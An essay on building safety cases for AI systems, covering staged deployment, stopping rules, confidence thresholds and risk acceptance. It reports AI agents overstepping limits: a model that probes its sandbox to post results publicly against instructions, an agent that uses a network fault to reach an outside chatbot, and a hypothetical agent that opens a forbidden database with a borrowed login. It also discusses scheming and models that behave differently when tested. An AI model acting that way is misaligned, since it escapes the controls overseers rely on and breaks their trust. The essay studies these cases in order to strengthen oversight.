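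A popular language model falls between the two. Its users soon discover common and obvious faults, which gives it some social validation. But they may not notice a subtle error, and a criminal who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it. Part of the validation also no longer applies when the developer replaces the model. Each program the model writes is also a new product that may have its own faults.

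Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, tested such programs by having language models write simulators of processes such as loan applications and then asking what would happen if something changed. In one set of records, every applicant had taken exactly one day to complete a form. One of the generated programs ignored the recorded times and always assumed one day. It reproduced all the recorded outcomes, but for an applicant who finished in one second, it predicted a time that was a day too late.

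Their checking tool, Vouch, makes small changes of the kind a question asks about and tests whether the program responds according to the stated rules. They compared it with the usual check, which asks only whether a program reproduces the recorded history. These are the results for programs written by two Claude models:

| Check | Wrong answers that remained |
|---|---|
| None | 277 |
| The program must reproduce the recorded history | 207 |
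| Vouch | 5 |

Vouch still accepted answers to about 80 per cent of the questions. Almost all of its advantage over the history check came from one of the three program-writing platforms, so other programs might benefit less. When the researchers changed the rules by adding one worker, every program failed the history check and Vouch accepted no answers.

Refusing to answer is a sensible response to a change the program can't handle. But Vouch could test the programs only because a document stated the rules of each process. A developer can use the same approach for a narrow task with clear rules, such as processing an application. No document states such rules for a general language model, so experts would have to say how it should respond.

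The table sets out which practices from simulation science and established software a developer can use in a safety case for a language model.

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the program | Yes, for the software that runs the network | It does not cover behaviour that the network learned in training |
| Comparing predictions with outcomes | Yes, for frequent and visible failures | Tests must resemble real use, and the model must not behave differently when tested |
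| Comparing several models | Only for questions about something outside the models | Agreement between other models does not show that this one is safe |
| Relying on a record of use | In part | The version and setting must be similar, and people must notice and report failures |
| Tracing behaviour to components | In part | Researchers must correctly predict what happens when they change a component |
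| Filtering a model's errors | Yes, where people know what an error looks like | The filter needs knowledge independent of the model, and the errors must not evade it |
| Averaging many outputs | Yes for forecasts, no for an agent's actions | One harmful action can be a disaster by itself |
| Using expert judgement to fill gaps | Yes, but it is weak on its own | Experts need relevant evidence or theory, and must give reasons that others can check |
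| Extrapolating from established laws | No, for the model's behaviour as a whole | No established theory predicts it in untested situations |
| Inferring a low risk of catastrophe from average skill | No | Too few outcomes exist to check the estimate, and a good average can hide a disastrous error |

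## Can confidence be built in stages, and when is it enough to proceed?

Weather forecasters can learn to trust a new model within months because they see the actual weather every day. A developer can get similar feedback about an AI system by writing down predictions of its behaviour, letting a few people use it, and comparing the results with the predictions before giving more people access. This works well for failures that are frequent, visible and easy to undo. When a catastrophe is possible, the developer needs far more confidence before the first trial, and small trials can supply little of it.

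### One cycle, from prediction to wider access

Suppose a developer has built an agent that maintains software. It wants to offer the agent to 200 of its own employees, who will give it about 10,000 tasks in a month. Before the trial, the team writes down three predictions and the result that would stop the expansion in each case (all the numbers here are invented):

| Prediction | Result that stops the expansion |
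|---|---|
| About three minor oversteps, such as editing a file outside the task, which staff can undo | Eight or more |
| No attempt to get round an access restriction | One attempt |
| Monitoring catches at least 45 of 50 violations that testers plant | Fewer than 45 |

If the agent's true rate is three oversteps per 10,000 tasks, and the oversteps are independent, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of producing eight or more, the number at which the rule stops the expansion. If the true rate is ten per 10,000, the rule will stop the expansion in 78 per cent of trials.

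At the end of the month, the team counts four oversteps, and the monitoring has caught 47 of the planted violations. But the team also finds in the records that the agent once used a colleague's login to open a database it had been told to leave alone. The number of oversteps is close to the prediction, but the team stops the expansion because of this one event. It withdraws the agent, adds borrowed logins to its list of hazards, fixes the permissions and writes a new test based on the incident. It then repeats the trial with the same 200 people. The team offers the agent to 2,000 people only if that trial meets the predictions.

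The team has to choose the stopping rules beforehand because, after a month of useful work, people may be tempted to call the incident a one-off. Results that are better than predicted also need an explanation. If the team expected three oversteps, it had only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so a clean month could mean the agent is better than expected or the monitoring is missing oversteps. The planted violations help distinguish these explanations, but only for the kinds of violation testers can imagine.

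A clean trial is also weak evidence about a much larger one. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 tasks without an attempt to get round a restriction still allow a rate of up to three in 10,000, which could produce about 30 attempts if the next stage has 100,000 tasks. The figure is the same whenever a stage is ten times the size of the clean record before it, because 3/n × 10n = 30. An assessor with no other information, who starts from Littlewood and Strigini's prior of ignorance, should give the larger stage about one chance in 11 of passing without a failure. The developer therefore has to widen access gradually and be able to cope with failures at each step.

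Some developers already make such predictions. AI Brief (2026) summarises an OpenAI method called Deployment Simulation, which estimates before launch how a model may behave afterwards. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and its predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If OpenAI predicted a behaviour in ten of every 100,000 conversations, an error of that size would mean the true number was about seven or 15, and half the errors would be larger. That is accurate enough to plan a limited trial, but a behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 12 per cent chance of appearing at all in 1.3 million.

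### A cycle that OpenAI went through

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some employees use a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the project it was working on asked contributors to submit results to a public GitHub page. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to the GitHub page. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

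OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that examines a whole series of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

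This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss. The replay is weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed them, because the same failures had shaped the new safeguards. It resembles the hydrologists' practice of adjusting a model until it fits the data they had kept back as a test. OpenAI also notes that a replayed model won't always attempt the same action again. The weeks of new use are a better test, but OpenAI gives no figures for them. It also published no numerical prediction made before the trial that outsiders could compare with the results.

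OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face. The breach began in a research test, so it doesn't contradict what the company wrote about internal use. But a developer that is careful about each deployment can still have a serious incident before deployment.

### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Before a model moves from one stage to the next, a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

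The company wants evidence gathering to start early. Its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, already covered large reinforcement learning runs. By November, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
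| Research | Isolated machines with no live internet connection | An approved safety case for each agentic job, and continuing attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break the isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor, including whether it evades restrictions and how it handles replayed coding work | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring |
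| External deployment | The public and the systems they use | More safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, a review of alerts from internal use and a published summary of results, plus outside testing for the most capable models | Alignment, filters, investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. The model may not have finished its safety training, and nobody individually checks the vast number of actions it takes. Research can also involve larger set-ups than public use. 日本時事新聞 mentions 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem. OpenAI's later stages therefore reach more users, but the first stage may involve the largest group of agents.

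An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows why a stopping rule should specify an action. An agent in training used a fault in its network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run failed to stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

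OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can stop any research job. *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj explains that each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. If the system fails, it refuses permission to every job.

If an alert in September had automatically triggered such a stop, the run would have ended after about 16 minutes. Detecting the problem would have taken nearly all of that time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but faster detection would do more to limit the harm. The system also depends on a person or program deciding to use it.

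### Where staging fails

#### Harms that need full scale

A trial with a few users can't show what happens when thousands of copies of a model interact, or when many organisations depend on the same one. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 agents form about 50 million. In the Hugging Face attack, the danger came largely from hundreds of agents sharing what they had found. Dependence also matters more at scale. A hospital that tries out an AI system can return to its old procedures if the system fails, but if every hospital in a country loses the system at once, they may not have enough trained staff to do so.

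A developer can try to run the full-scale version in isolation first. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on the isolation to contain the largest group of agents, and the reliability of that isolation is itself a claim in the safety case.

#### Harms that nobody can reverse

Stopping a model prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results publicly, the company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cited the model's work. The leak did no harm, since the results were only about a faster way to train a small language model. But a developer could not take back stolen model weights (the numbers that define a trained network) or instructions for making a virus either.

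For harms like these, the developer needs evidence before the first exposure. It can test the system on harmless substitutes, such as a simulated power station or a safe laboratory task, but then it has to judge how closely the substitute resembles the real thing.

#### Capabilities that arrive later

The results of a successful trial may no longer apply if someone gives the model new tools or trains it further. The developer's knowledge of a model can change too. In August 2026 OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of ability at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September further evidence had convinced the company that Astra had reached it. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

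A safety case should state which changes would return the system to an earlier stage, including new training, new tools or a higher test score. For the most dangerous abilities, waiting until release to add safeguards may be too late, even if the release is cautious. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, but for one at the "Critical" level it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

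Staging is least informative about a model that deliberately waits to act on bad aims until it has access to important systems. Such a model would pass every small trial, just as a harmless one would.

### How much confidence a decision needs

OpenAI's framework requires a developer to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, which leaves somebody to decide what is sufficient. The answer depends on what happens if the safety claim is wrong. Let c be the confidence that the claim is true, B the benefit of going ahead if it is, and L the loss from going ahead if it isn't. On average, going ahead does more good than harm if

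c × B > (1 − c) × L, which means c > L / (L + B).

The table applies this to three invented decisions.

| Decision | Loss if the claim is false, compared with the benefit if it is true | Confidence needed | Is 95% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reversible trial with 200 employees | 5 times | 83% | Yes |
| A public release that could cause costly but repairable failures | 50 times | 98% | No |
| A release that could cause a catastrophe | 1,000,000 times | 99.9999% | No |

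Confidence of 95 per cent is more than enough in the first row and far too low in the last. A developer should also be sure that a "reversible" trial can be reversed. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the stop mechanism fails when it is needed, and that the loss would then be 1,000 times the benefit instead of five times. The average loss rises to about 25 times the benefit, which raises the required confidence to 96 per cent, just above the 95 per cent available.

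This calculation gives only the minimum confidence needed to proceed. Even above that threshold, waiting may be better if another month of tests would settle the question. The formula also lets one person's gain offset another's loss, which people who bear the risk without sharing the benefit may reasonably reject.

For the worst harms, L is hard to state. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems to be infinite and no level of confidence would be enough. They suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible accept a risk once the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so the difficulty remains. The principle also needs a limit above which a risk is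 intolerable regardless of the cost of reducing it, as British defence requires.

#### When a weaker claim is more useful

A developer can often raise its confidence by claiming less. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that an agent never damages a customer's record, and 99.9 per cent confident that the agent damages at most one record in 1,000 tasks. The second claim is at least as probable as the first, because an agent that never damages records also satisfies the second claim.

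Suppose a cautious assessor assumes that if a claim is false, the agent damages a record in one task out of ten. If the assessor has 10% doubt about the absolute claim that the agent never damages a record, the expected rate of damage is at most 0.1 × 0.1, or ten records per 1,000 tasks. If the assessor has 0.1% doubt about the weaker claim that the agent damages a record in at most one task in 1,000, the expected rate is at most 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 1.1 records per 1,000 tasks. The weaker claim gives a limit about nine times lower because the assessor doubts it much less.

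The weaker claim is useful here because staff can restore a damaged record, but it would be worthless if each failure could kill thousands of people. Limits on where and how the model is used can be more helpful than limits on the failure rate. A developer that can't show its model is harmless may be able to show that 200 known users can't connect it to anything important, which may be enough for the trial. The trial's success wouldn't then justify dropping those limits.

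### Will companies produce strong cases in time?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that AI companies will produce high-assurance safety cases for very powerful systems. He means thorough arguments that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps below 0.25 per cent over a company's whole existence. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, he puts the chance that they will produce such a safety case at less than 20 per cent.

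He gives two main technical reasons. Companies would have to protect their models from theft by the most capable governments, and they would have to rule out scheming. He can imagine very favourable evidence lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3 per cent. The developer would still need to reduce the risk about twelvefold to get below 0.25 per cent, for example by showing that it could control a scheming model.

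Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead without such a case. A pause long enough to produce one could last many years and would ruin a company whose competitors carried on. He thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause alone, since it could use its own powerful models to reduce the danger from others.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence that companies will accept delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on the models it planned to release. In September it stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI expects releases to slow because it is demanding stronger evidence throughout training. These delays are still close to what Greenblatt predicted, because he expected companies to delay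 a little for safety and doubted only that they would stop for years.

A rule that applied to every company would answer Greenblatt better, because no company would lose its position by waiting. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes such a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Greenblatt's forecast assumes that governments and companies are unlikely to agree on such a strong rule quickly, and one company's proposal does not yet show that he is wrong.

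#### Does arguing for safety distort people's thinking?

Greenblatt's second objection would apply even if companies had plenty of time. He thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will make them worse at noticing that it isn't. He would prefer them to collect evidence about the risk and report what they find.

Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long made the same complaint about badly written cases, and that a good case collects evidence about risk throughout development. This fairly describes what a safety case should be, but Greenblatt is predicting how people will behave, and the Nimrod case shows that they can behave as he fears.

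Changing the document's title would not be enough to prevent this. Anthropic's sabotage report estimated a risk instead of arguing for safety, yet the company still missed the mistake about training that METR exposed by asking questions. A more promising remedy is to have somebody else argue that the system is dangerous, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did in their counter-cases. Nobody appears to have tested whether researchers find more faults when they write a safety case, a risk report or a counter-case. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run, since the organisers could plant the faults themselves.

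### Proofs, development history and imperfect cases

#### Guaranteed safe AI

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI would replace much of the expert judgement with a quantitative proof. A developer writes a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and an exact specification of what must not happen. A verification program then checks a proof that the probability of the AI system breaking the specification is no higher than a stated limit. Such a proof would cover even situations that nobody had tested, provided that the model of the world also covered them.

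Feakins and colleagues expect these methods will be hard to apply to large general-purpose networks, because engineers have long found them hard to use even on more modest software. The best reply is that the developer can prove something about a smaller program that checks the network's actions and blocks the forbidden ones, without having to prove anything about the inside of the network.

OpenAI put Control Room's stop mechanism in the software that runs its models because that code is central and uniform, whereas researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. Engineers might well be able to prove that once Control Room marks a job as stopped, the job gets no more output after 35 seconds. But they could not prove that the monitoring will recognise every dangerous job, because nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous job.

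A proof also depends on an accurate description of the world. If engineers had proved in September that their intended network settings blocked every route to the internet, the agent could still have used the fault in the actual settings. The engineers might have found the fault by checking those settings directly. Proof can establish some bottom-level claims very firmly, but experts still have to judge whether the specification is right and whether the description matches reality.

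#### Safety from decisions made during development

Feakins and colleagues want developers to build the safety case alongside the system. Developers would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the risk from any they can't eliminate, and finally record what remains. In the paper's example, the training data contain information that could help someone make a weapon, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of this material. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this is imperfect and adds a further safeguard. It then documents the remaining risk and asks someone to accept it.

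They also disagree with earlier work by Hilton and colleagues, which implied that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter mainly for weak systems. They think such arguments become more important as systems become more capable and harder to understand. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack support their view.

A sceptic can answer that careful decisions don't guarantee a safe result, because AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect behaviour. This limitation applies to one of the examples that Feakins and colleagues cite, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming in their tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 cases in a million similar tasks, and a model that recognised the tests might do worse elsewhere.

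Developers need evidence from both training records and tests because each can expose errors in the other. Training records can explain why a test result is misleading, for example when rewards have affected what a model writes in its reasoning. Tests can show that a sensible decision during training didn't have the intended effect.

#### Is an imperfect case better than none?

Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases partly for making hidden assumptions explicit. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking by researchers. He found that working on such cases drew his attention to dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use.

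The strongest argument for an imperfect safety case is that the company will make a decision anyway, and a written case lets critics identify the unsupported steps. They can't do that if the company's leaders simply feel that a model is safe. But leaders who might have hesitated to act on a feeling may feel entitled to act on a long document, even though it adds very little evidence.

An imperfect safety case is therefore most useful for decisions it can support, such as whether to run a small, reversible trial. Being better than unstated judgement is far too low a standard when a catastrophe is possible. The evidence may be insufficient, and the people who wrote the case must be able to say so without losing their jobs or bonuses.

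### Who accepts the remaining risk?

OpenAI's leadership acts as the duty holder who accepts the remaining risk. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

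Neither the experts who estimate a probability nor the assessors who review a case have authority to accept the risk on the public's behalf. An assessor can report that the evidence is weak, and a senior manager with a veto can stop a training run, but neither represents the people outside the company who might be harmed. The arrangement also leaves the decision to people who benefit from a release.

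California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes too late for the people affected to have a say in whether the company should take the risk. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI.

Who should accept a risk depends on who would suffer if the claim were wrong. A company can reasonably accept the risk that an agent will damage the company's files in a trial it can stop. If customers could lose money or data, they need enough information to refuse the product. If a failure could kill large numbers of people who never used the model, there is a strong case for giving the decision to a public authority that can block the release. The authority would still need experts to tell it how much confidence the evidence supports, but it would not have to let the developer decide how much confidence is enough.
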